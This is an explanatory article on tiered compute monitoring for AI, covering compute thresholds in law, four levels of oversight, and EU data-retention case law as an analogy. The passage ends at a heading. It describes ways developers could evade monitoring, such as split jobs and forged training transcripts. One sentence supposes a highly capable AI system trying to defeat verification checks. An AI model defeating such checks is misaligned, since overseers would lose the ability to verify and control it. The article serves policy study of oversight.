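# Tiered compute monitoring: tying oversight of AI computing to evidence of dangerous capability

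## What is tiered compute monitoring?

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who uses large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), how much they use, and for what. Tiered compute monitoring is a proposal to base how closely authorities watch on evidence of dangerous capabilities, which are things an AI model can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. Authorities would start with light reporting, look more closely if AI systems proved to have such capabilities, and scale back when the evidence justified it. No government appears to run such a scheme, but several attach legal duties to very large computing jobs, and researchers have published many of the scheme's components separately.

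### Compute and the records it leaves

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, while the size of a job is the total number of operations it requires. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken that total to the distance a car has travelled.

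The total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of their capacity that does useful work, and the time they run. For example, a developer might use 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the H100's peak as 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes 40% utilisation. The chips run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds.

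10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The answer depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues use in their estimate, the same job takes 40 days. With 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, a developer could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. Both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matter because legislators have written them into law.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training uses data to adjust the parameters repeatedly until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to produce a reply is called inference. A single reply takes far less compute than training, but a popular service produces replies for hundreds of millions of people, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A regulator can therefore learn little from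 a model's training compute about how heavily the model is used afterwards.

Jobs on this scale are hard to carry out unnoticed. A developer has to buy thousands of chips from a small number of suppliers, house them and supply them with a great deal of electricity. If it rents chips instead, the cloud provider that owns them has records of their use. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues list what a data-centre operator can normally see of a customer's work: the number and type of chips, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through. This information is limited, but it supports some inferences. A cluster of chips that answers users' questions needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. The number of chips and the hours they are used also limit how large a job can be. In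 the example above, an observer who knew nothing about utilisation and had seen no code or data could still say that the month's work came to at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Few people would be monitored in this way. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, at what they call an optimistic rental price. No university laboratory or private customer buys that much compute.

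These records cannot show what the resulting model can do. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to a model's prediction error, from prediction error to capability, and from capability to risk. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, predicted protein folding at a superhuman level after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the total in the worked example. To assess danger, a regulator therefore has to test models as well as monitor compute.

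### A rule with four parts

Tiered compute monitoring ties oversight of large-scale AI computing to evidence of dangerous capability. A rule might keep monitoring at the lowest level unless a designated certifier finds that the evidence meets a trigger fixed in advance. Monitoring would then move to the level set for that trigger, and move back once the certifier finds that the evidence no longer supports the higher level.

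A monitoring level specifies what authorities collect, about whom, and who may see it. A workable scheme might have four levels, from light reporting at level 1 to the closest scrutiny at level 4. The trigger is a finding that moves monitoring from one level to another. It would usually be based on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified task. The certifier is the person or body whose finding has legal effect, so a company's press release or a minister's alarm is not enough to change the level. The way back down is a set of conditions, also written in advance, for ending the more intrusive level.

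In a hypothetical country, cloud providers file a quarterly list of customers who have used more than a certain number of chips. Evaluators then find that a new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and the certifier confirms the result. The country moves up a level, and providers must now report large jobs as they begin and state their purpose. Two years later, the hospitals have repaired their systems, and attacks by the same model and its successors fail in repeated tests. The certifier records this, and providers go back to filing the quarterly list.

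The evidence in this example concerns one model, but every large customer has to report more, and most of them have done nothing dangerous. The justification must be that others with similar amounts of compute could soon build or run something similar. This is plausible for leading general-purpose models, whose capability depends heavily on compute. The justification is much weaker for a specialised model that needs little compute, because the people able to copy it would not appear in the records.

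Lawyers would judge each level by its proportionality, a test for measures that restrict rights. The measure must suit its aim, go no further than the aim requires, and not impose a burden that outweighs the aim's value. A quarterly list of large customers reveals little, so a modest reason can justify it. Examining what those customers compute could expose trade secrets and personal data, so it needs a much stronger reason. Heim and Koessler reach a similar principle from regulatory design. In their view, a crude indicator of risk should trigger only light, provisional duties, and heavier duties should wait for a better indicator.

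A scheme with a single fixed depth of monitoring has trouble with this test. If legislators choose deep monitoring at the outset, a company training a weather model must open its work to inspection because of harms nobody has demonstrated. With shallow monitoring, the authorities will have only a list of customers and chip-hours when someone does demonstrate the harm. The same scheme can be too intrusive at first and too shallow a few years later. Adjusting the level of monitoring can address both problems, but this depends on evidence arriving early enough to act on and on a certifier whom companies and the public will believe.

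### The thresholds now in law

Existing law uses a simpler device, the compute threshold, which is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler explain that the company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The presumption substitutes for a judgement about the model's capabilities until somebody makes one.

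Three US states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. New York's figure is identical to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and both states count later training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) towards the total. New York's original bill also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois adopted the same figure this year, and its law and New York's both take effect on 1 January 2027. The heavier duties in Illinois apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

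The state laws do include definitions of danger. Illinois, for example, defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition determines what a developer has to plan for, but whether the law covers the developer at all depends on the operation count.

At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required developers to report at 10^26 operations, and it went further than the state laws towards monitoring compute itself. It required reporting of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, the combined peak speed of 100,000 chips like those in the worked example. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers who buy enough compute for a 10^26-operation run. President Trump revoked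 the order on taking office. His administration's voluntary testing arrangement of June 2026 sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

So the binding thresholds are fixed amounts of compute, and none depends on evidence of what a model can do. The same amount of compute also produces more capable models over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could achieve with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP what now takes 10^25, and would fall well below the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that capability can also grow with little or no extra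 training compute, for example by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, or by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which may be unremarkable by then.

*Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests keeping the compute threshold current by pegging it to the most capable publicly known model, so that it moves without new legislation. The threshold would still be based on compute, though, and a leading model that turned out to be harmless would move it just as a dangerous one would.

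### Where the idea comes from

The proposal combines two older ideas. The first is the if-then commitment, a rule of the form "if a model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place", which the writer Holden Karnofsky set out in 2024. The second comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which has held that the more intrusive the retention of communications data is, the more important its purpose must be.

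Much of the rest of the idea comes from research on compute. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing one should lead to evaluations, and the results should determine which protective measures the developer has to take. They would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, which is a small version of moving back down a tier. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a mechanism for updating it.

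The safeguards come from Sastry and colleagues, who advise regulators to review compute controls "at least every year" because changing circumstances can leave a control too loose or too strict. They also recommend limits, in statute where possible, on what regulators may request and from whom, together with judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. An annual review is weaker than a trigger, however, because it requires regulators to look at the rules but does not specify which findings should change them or in which direction.

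No law or published proposal yet appears to deepen the monitoring of compute after a certified finding of dangerous capability and reduce it again after a later finding. Some recent proposals come close. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list capability thresholds under the heading of compute monitoring and want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured, but the responses they give as examples are stopping development and tightening security. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers with published criteria and an independent body to certify them. They would hold a system provisionally in a stricter tier until its developer supplies evidence of safety, but their tiers govern who may use a model. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes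 if-then thresholds for the automation of AI research, but crossing one would prompt the government to encourage companies to shift staff and chips towards safer work. The report separately recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute.

Two bills that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 show the gap most clearly. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the first would define frontier models by what they can do, and a board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and periodically reassess them. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The second bill would make data centres report their electricity and water use once their power demand reaches 25 megawatts, whether or not they do any AI work. King &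 Spalding thinks neither bill is likely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

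## What could each level of monitoring see?

The levels of a tiered scheme have to differ in what an authority can learn. The four levels here are an example based on published proposals. At level 1, operators register large clusters of chips and developers report very large training runs. At level 2, cloud providers verify the identity of large customers and keep records of their usage for a fixed time. At level 3, someone checks a developer's account of a job against independent evidence. At level 4, inspectors have continuing access to jobs, code, data and models.

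*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that the think tank RAND released before formal peer review, offers a way to judge the levels. It is mainly about states checking one another, but the logic also holds inside one country. An authority has to establish that developers described their declared jobs truthfully, that those jobs comply with the rules, that the known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no hidden data centres exist. A scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer who wants to cheat will pick whichever check is easiest to beat.

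### Level 1: a register and a report

The operator of a data centre tells a government office where its AI chips are, how many it has and how fast they run. A developer notifies the same office when a training run passes a compute threshold. Officials can compare the two reports and query any run too large for the reported cluster, but otherwise they accept both reports without verification.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reporting limit for clusters in President Biden's revoked order, 10^20 operations a second, was too high to catch every cluster able to train a leading model. The paper estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Those chips have a combined peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations a second, so a developer could have carried out a reportable run on a cluster it didn't have to report.

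A register shows who could train a large model, but it contains only the chips that owners declare. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes to close part of this gap with a directory that tracks every AI chip from the factory to its final owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would have to account for it. Barnett and colleagues give the tracking of chip shipments their top grade for readiness, meaning that it faces no technological hurdle. They give their lowest grade to chips that report their own location, because no working prototype exists. By 2023, companies had also bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments may be unable to find.

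Every higher level has the same weakness. Customer checks and code inspections reveal little about a data centre that is missing from the register, so a country that invests in level 4 and neglects level 1 will mainly monitor the companies that register honestly.

Level 1 needs a form, an office and a legal duty, the last of which probably takes longest. If the government later ends the scheme, it still has the list of data centres, which stays useful for years because data centres do not move. Baker and colleagues regard this information as less sensitive than records of what the chips compute. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of targeting.

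### Level 2: customer checks and usage records

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious ones, a practice called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023) adapt it to cloud computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A customer who wants a very large amount of compute gives the provider its company documents, the names of its directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider checks these against government registers and asks in general terms what the compute is for.

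The provider then counts the customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and converts them into operations. Warnings go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold before completing the checks, the provider ends its access. The government hears only about customers who match a high-risk profile, such as companies that are on a sanctions list, have unexplained funding, or ask for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider never opens the customer's code or data.

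Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or well above the threshold, and the larger orders already go through sales teams.

The other part of level 2 is the usage records, which in this illustration the provider keeps for twelve months and then deletes. A much shorter period would not work, because leading models take months to train and the provider would delete the first records before training ended.

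Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data providers record. Customers can hardly falsify the chip counts and hours on their bills. Providers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer can disguise these measurements, but probably only by making the job run more slowly.

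This information helps a provider recognise what kind of job a customer ran. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns. Software trained on such measurements has distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. That result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider with 2,000 large jobs a year would mislabel 100 of them, and Heim and colleagues worry about the consequences of reporting a false positive to a regulator.

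Customers can also split a job between providers. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began dividing their deposits to stay below the limit, and an AI developer could likewise train a model for a few weeks with one provider and continue with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who rents 60,000 H100s for three weeks performs less than a quarter of 10^26 operations, but the provider can still detect the project from the size of the cluster.

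A customer who uses several small clusters at once is harder to catch. Providers would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may forbid. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. Shell companies would still make customers hard to identify, as they do in banking.

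A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but the company would then keep the records on itself.

The technology for level 2 largely exists, but the law has lagged behind. A 2021 US executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their customers, but the department did not publish a proposed rule until early 2024. Passing a rule does not guarantee compliance. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators left the bank reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and that reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

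When level 2 ends, so does the duty to keep records, but many of the records will remain because providers collected billing data before the scheme and will continue to do so. Ending the scheme mainly removes the government's claim on that data and, if the law requires it, the extra identity files.

### Level 3: checking what developers declare

At level 3, a developer declares which chips it used, when, for how long and to produce which model. Someone else then checks the declaration, most simply by comparing it with the provider's job records. This comparison can expose a false date or a training run passed off as a service for customers, but it cannot show which model the developer trained or on what data. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently establish either without looking at the customer's code or data.

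Shavit's design obtains the missing evidence from the chips themselves. It works in five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. It computes a "hash" of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing practical about the original but would change if the original changed.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
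3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to it. The inspector's software reruns a few short stretches of the training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy.
5. Once the transcript holds up, the software checks it against the rules, for example on total compute, forbidden data or performance in a capability evaluation.

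The inspector does not have to visit every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and wants to hide a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Spread over a year, the run occupies 314 chips, so a chip picked at random has a 0.314% chance of being one of them. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it saved at least one in the past month. A single inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 0.3%. For a 90% chance of finding evidence at least once, the number of inspections n has to satisfy:

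(1 − 0.00298)^n = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 771 a year

An inspector would need 60 inspections for a run of about 10^26 FLOP but more than 24,000 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so the method is impractical for small runs. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

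The arithmetic is sound, but the system does not exist. Shavit calls it a high-level design with open problems, some of them serious. Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same result, because the hardware introduces small errors, so the inspector has to accept a near match. Other researchers have forged transcripts that passed an early version of the test. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to recognise it, so some chips would have to be exempt. Heim and colleagues are more hopeful that outside measurements can tell such jobs apart.

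Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to gather the same evidence. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, as in Shavit's design. Devices on the network cables could copy the data that passes between chips so that it can be compared with the declared job. Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much work a data centre did, and a trusted computer could then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. Operators could fit some of the network devices and sensors to existing chips, but insecure chips might need replacing before the first method would work.

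Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until research has advanced substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very hard to build checks that withstand a highly capable AI system trying to defeat them.

A regulator could start comparing declarations with job records soon after level 2 was running. Evidence from the chips would take years to become available, because manufacturers would have to build in the features and data centres would have to buy the new chips.

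### Raw records or a yes-or-no answer

Two versions of level 3 could use the same evidence but differ greatly in what the government learns. In the raw-records version, the developer or provider sends job logs and training transcripts to a government office, where analysts study them. In the yes-or-no version, the developer loads the same material into a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected, with no outside connection. An agreed program compares the declaration with the evidence, and only the result leaves the cluster.

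A thousand yes-or-no answers reveal at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a line or two of text, while a single saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes. Anyone who steals that copy has the model, so a government archive of transcripts would be among the most valuable targets for hackers.

The yes-or-no version must also address distrust on both sides, because the developer fears that the tests will extract its secrets and the authority fears that a developer who sees the tests will learn to pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep its tests hidden while the program limits their output and stops them from reading the model's parameters.

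An advantage of raw records is that analysts can return to them with new questions, for instance if a certain kind of training data turns out to produce dangerous models. With yes-or-no answers, the authority can ask a new question about an old job only if the developer has kept the transcript. A "no" is also hard to interpret, since it could result from fraud, a faulty sensor or a clerical mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation, and only later demanding more intrusive checks.

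Providers could send job records to a government now. The yes-or-no version is less intrusive but also less ready, because it needs reliable transcript checks and clusters that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list both among the unsolved problems.

Confidential computing, one of the building blocks, is already in use. A chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so neither party sees the other's inputs. Nvidia and other chip designers offer or have announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues see reasons to think current versions can be hacked, which matters less between cooperating partners than between rival states.

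Until the technology matures, legal limits on access can take its place. Heim and colleagues propose that in many cases providers should keep the records themselves and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. The government would then have no archive of its own, which may also help the scheme in court.

After monitoring ends, the raw-records version leaves the government with copies of the records, and developers have to trust it to delete them. The yes-or-no version leaves a list of answers. If the evidence came from the chips, their logging features also remain, and a later government could switch them back on.

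### Level 4: continuing access

At level 4, inspectors work inside the developer's systems and see jobs as staff submit them. They also read the code, sample the training data and run capability evaluations on models before release. At the data centre, they check the chips against the register.

Inspectors would learn things that the other levels miss. A developer can give a model a dangerous skill by fine-tuning it with a tiny fraction of the original compute, which hardly shows in usage records. An inspector who reads the code can notice the fine-tuning, and one who tests the model afterwards can measure its effect. Inspectors can't check copies that have already been taken off-site. As Shavit notes, people can copy a trained model undetectably and run it on consumer chips.

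Level 4 access goes far beyond present practice. Cloud providers look at customers' code and data only when they have permission, when they need to keep their systems running, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give providers direct access for routine checks. Level 4 would therefore need a specific legal power, and it makes sense only for the few developers whose models could plausibly have the capability in question.

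Monitoring by human inspectors requires no new chips. Barnett and colleagues give continuous government oversight of data centres their top readiness grade and put audit teams embedded in AI companies one grade lower, because these teams still need significant work. Monitoring through special chip hardware gets the lowest grade. These grades are preliminary, but if they are roughly right, a government could have level 4 in place years before the yes-or-no version of level 3. A government in a hurry might then choose the most intrusive level because it is the easiest to set up. The main delay would be finding inspectors who understand the work, whom the leading AI companies also want to hire.

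Staff can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the measures that need the least preparation. How well the programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

Inspectors will still remember what they read after level 4 ends. A law can require files to be deleted, but it can protect what inspectors remember only through a duty of secrecy and perhaps a waiting period before they join a competitor.

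### Watching a job and stopping it

None of the four levels includes the power to halt a job. Cloud providers have that power in practice, since they can close any customer's account, and Egan and Heim would let the regulator order them to do so. But Heim and colleagues say it is crucial to keep verification separate from enforcement. The IAEA similarly checks whether states comply and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

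One reason for the separation is the cost of mistakes. Heim and Koessler put the rental price of a 10^26-operation run at $70 million, which is nearly $800,000 a day for a job lasting 90 days. An official who wrongly stops such a job for a week wastes more than $5 million, whereas a mistaken query causes only some paperwork. Companies will also accept monitoring equipment more readily if nobody can use it to shut them down.

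Some hardware would combine monitoring with enforcement. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof chips that verify compliance by making it impossible to run a forbidden job. They advise caution with such devices and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The provider's automatic cut-off at level 2 is a mild case of the same problem. A scheme could limit the cut-off to cases of missing identity documents and require a separate legal decision for any halt on grounds of danger.

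### Intrusive in what respect?

Intrusiveness has at least four dimensions: how detailed the data is, how many people it covers, how long it is kept, and who may see it. A single number from 1 to 4 can't show all of these, so the table compares the levels on each dimension and on the practical points above. The entries on coverage and retention were chosen for illustration.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3, raw records | Level 3, yes-or-no | Level 4 |
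|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detail** | Location and size of clusters, total compute of large runs | Owners, stated purpose, chip-hours, type of job | Job logs, possibly full training transcripts | Whether a declaration is true and the job complies | Jobs, code, data and models |
| **Who is covered** | Operators of large clusters, developers above the threshold | Large compute customers | Developers above the threshold | Developers above the threshold | A few named developers |
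| **Kept for** | As long as the cluster exists | 12 months | A period fixed by law | Answers only | The length of the inspection |
| **Who sees it** | Government office | Provider; government in high-risk cases | Government analysts | Developer; government gets the answer | Inspectors |
| **Main gap** | Undeclared chips | Split jobs, shell companies | Small runs, false records | Small runs, questions nobody asked | Hidden data centres, leaked models |
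| **Readiness** | Works today | Mostly works today | Works for job logs; chip evidence is a design | Pilots and designs | Possible with human inspectors |
| **Main delay** | Passing a law | Passing and enforcing a law | Replacing chips, if they supply the evidence | Research, then building trusted clusters | Recruiting experts |
| **What remains** | The list | Billing data, identity files | Government copies | Answers, logging hardware | What inspectors know |

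Checks on training mostly concern companies, and Heim and colleagues note that privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals much more than firms. Checks on how a model is used can involve individuals' data, including what people typed and what the model replied. A level 4 inspection of one company could therefore expose the conversations of hundreds of millions of users.

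A government can also escalate on only one dimension. After a worrying finding about cyberattacks, it could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so that more developers fill in the same short form. It could make providers keep the same records for two years instead of one, or let an intelligence agency read them. It could also put only one developer under level 4. Egan and Heim similarly propose light identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks for those above a threshold. If a law only required a "move to level 3", officials would have to settle most of these questions themselves, so the law should set the detail, coverage, retention and access separately for each level.

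## How does the Court of Justice match surveillance to its purpose?

Since 2014 the Court of Justice has ruled on laws that require telephone and internet companies to keep records of how their customers communicate. Like the monitoring levels, these laws differ in detail, coverage, retention and access, and the Court has worked out which purposes can justify each degree of intrusion. None of the cases is about AI, so a compute scheme can borrow the Court's reasoning but is seldom bound by it.

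Traffic data shows whom somebody contacted, when and for how long. Location data shows where the device was, and civil identity data includes details such as a name and address. None of these records contain what people say or write. In *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020), the central ruling on the subject, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that traffic and location data taken together can reveal a person's daily habits, movements, friendships, health or political opinions. It considered such a profile no less sensitive than the content of the messages.

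The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids anyone but the users to store this data, except that a company may keep what it needs to run its service and send bills. Governments may make further exceptions only for a fixed list of purposes, including national security and fighting crime. The Court reads these exceptions narrowly so that they don't become the rule.

### From a ban to a scale

In 2006 the EU made a very large exception of its own, the Data Retention Directive, which required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years so that police could use it against serious crime. The Court struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A briefing for the European Parliament, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), describes the directive's main defects. Companies had to keep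 records on people with no connection to any crime, and the directive did little to limit which officials could see them or why. The retention period also did not depend on how useful the data was or whom it concerned.

National laws of the same kind remained. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) the Court held that governments could not order general retention to fight crime either, but could order targeted retention, limited to certain people, places, periods or kinds of communication. A court or independent body would have to approve requests to see the data, and the authorities would have to tell the people concerned once telling them would no longer endanger the investigation.

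*Ministerio Fiscal* (2018) settled when less intrusive surveillance is justified. Spanish authorities wanted to know who owned the SIM cards activated in a stolen phone. The Court allowed access to the owners' names and addresses because these reveal so little that prosecuting ordinary crime is reason enough. An ordinary theft would not have justified access to their movements and contacts.

In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court brought these rulings together. The case concerned French and Belgian laws, some of which served national security, a purpose the Court had not yet examined under the directive. The Court held that the directive applies even to those laws because they put duties on private companies. It ranked national security above serious crime and serious threats to public security, and those above crime in general. A court must first assess how seriously a measure interferes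 with people's rights, then check whether its purpose is important enough to justify that interference. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, governments cannot avoid the ranking by labelling plainly minor offences "serious crime".

The table summarises the scheme, including a change that the Court made in 2024.

| Measure | Permitted purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **General retention of traffic and location data** | National security | A serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit; effective review by a court or independent body |
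| **Automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data** | National security | The same kind of threat, a time limit and effective review; reliable and non-discriminatory criteria; a human check of every match |
| **Real-time collection of traffic and location data** | Preventing terrorism | A valid reason to suspect the person; prior review by a court or independent body |
| **Targeted retention of traffic and location data** | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Objective and non-discriminatory limits, for example by person or place; a renewable time limit |
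| **Quick freeze of data a company already has** | Serious crime, national security | Only data that may shed light on the offence or threat; a fixed period; judicial review |
| **General retention of IP addresses (source only)** | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security; since 2024 also ordinary crime, if companies keep the data strictly separate | No longer than strictly necessary; strict rules on use |
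| **General retention of civil identity data** | Crime of any kind, public security, national security | Safeguards against abuse; no fixed time limit |

The entry on IP addresses shows that judges also consider whether investigators have another way to reach the same result, rather than applying the scale mechanically. An IP address identifies an internet connection and reveals little by itself, but an investigator can use it to follow a person from one website to the next. The Court therefore ruled in 2020 that keeping IP addresses is a serious interference. It still let governments order companies to keep everyone's source addresses for serious purposes, partly because the address may be the only lead when somebody commits a crime online.

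In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a case from Ireland, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) explained that a government may target data retention at airports, stations or districts with a high rate of serious crime, even if nobody there is under suspicion. The authorities may, and in some cases must, redraw an area when the circumstances that justified choosing it change. Governments may also target retention by criteria other than people and places, as long as these are objective and do not reintroduce general retention indirectly.

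The French law required companies to screen all their users' data automatically for patterns that might point to a terrorist threat. The Court applied the same threat condition as for general retention and noted that such analysis always has some margin of error. An official must therefore re-examine each match before the authorities take any step against the person. That precaution would suit compute monitoring too, since software that recognises types of computing job also makes mistakes.

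### The conditions for keeping everyone's records

General retention keeps records of a whole population's movements and contacts. Under *La Quadrature du Net I*, a government that orders it needs solid grounds for believing that the country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The Court defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country or directly threaten its population. Terrorism is its main example. Because a foreseeable threat is enough, a government can act before an attack, but it must point to concrete circumstances.

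Each order must also have an end date and last no longer than a foreseeable period. The government may renew it if the threat persists, but the retention must not become systematic. However, the Court set no maximum length for an order and no limit on renewals. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, report that this supposedly exceptional retention has in effect become permanent in France and Denmark. Chloé Berthélémy works for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and Jesper Lund chairs its Danish member IT-Pol.

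Finally, a court or an independent administrative body must review the order and issue a binding decision. The reviewer checks that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place. The judgment expressly requires prior approval for real-time collection. For general retention, it requires "effective review" but doesn't specify when, although Mildebrath and González Vidal list this as prior review. The timing would matter in an emergency, when a government wants companies to stop deleting data the same night.

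A retention law normally has to rest on objective criteria that connect the data with the purpose of retaining it. The Court held that the existence of the threat can itself establish this connection, even for the records of millions of people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Once the threat has passed, the government therefore has nothing left to connect those people with the purpose of the order.

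A government cannot avoid these conditions by keeping the data for only a short time. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the Court later applied them in *SpaceNet* to the retention of most traffic and location data for several weeks.

### Why serious crime does not qualify

*Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* addressed whether governments could use general retention to fight crime. Irish companies had kept phone records under a 2011 law, and prosecutors had used some of them against a defendant known as G.D. The Irish courts had to decide whether that law was valid. At the hearing, the European Commission argued that particularly serious crime should be treated the same way as a threat to national security. The argument has some force, since the worst crimes destroy lives whether or not they endanger the state.

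The Court rejected the Commission's approach for reasons of duration as much as harm. Even the most serious crime is a general and permanent risk, since any large country can predict that people will commit murders next year. A national security threat, by contrast, requires specific circumstances that have arisen and that justify a measure for a limited period. If a permanent risk were enough, an order for general retention would never have to end. The Court added that the approach would create a new category between national security and public security.

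Ireland and France had also objected that only general retention works against serious crime. The Court replied that investigators can combine several tools, including targeted retention, quick freezes and identity data, and that difficulty in defining the targets doesn't entitle a government to cover everybody. Police forces have some reason to be dissatisfied with this answer. A quick freeze saves only what a company still has, and Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2025 report in which Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warned that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive. Estonia has called the targeting criteria impractical. The Court accepted that the ban has drawbacks, but held that even the state's duty to protect victims cannot justify records on practically the entire population.

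### Keeping data and looking at it

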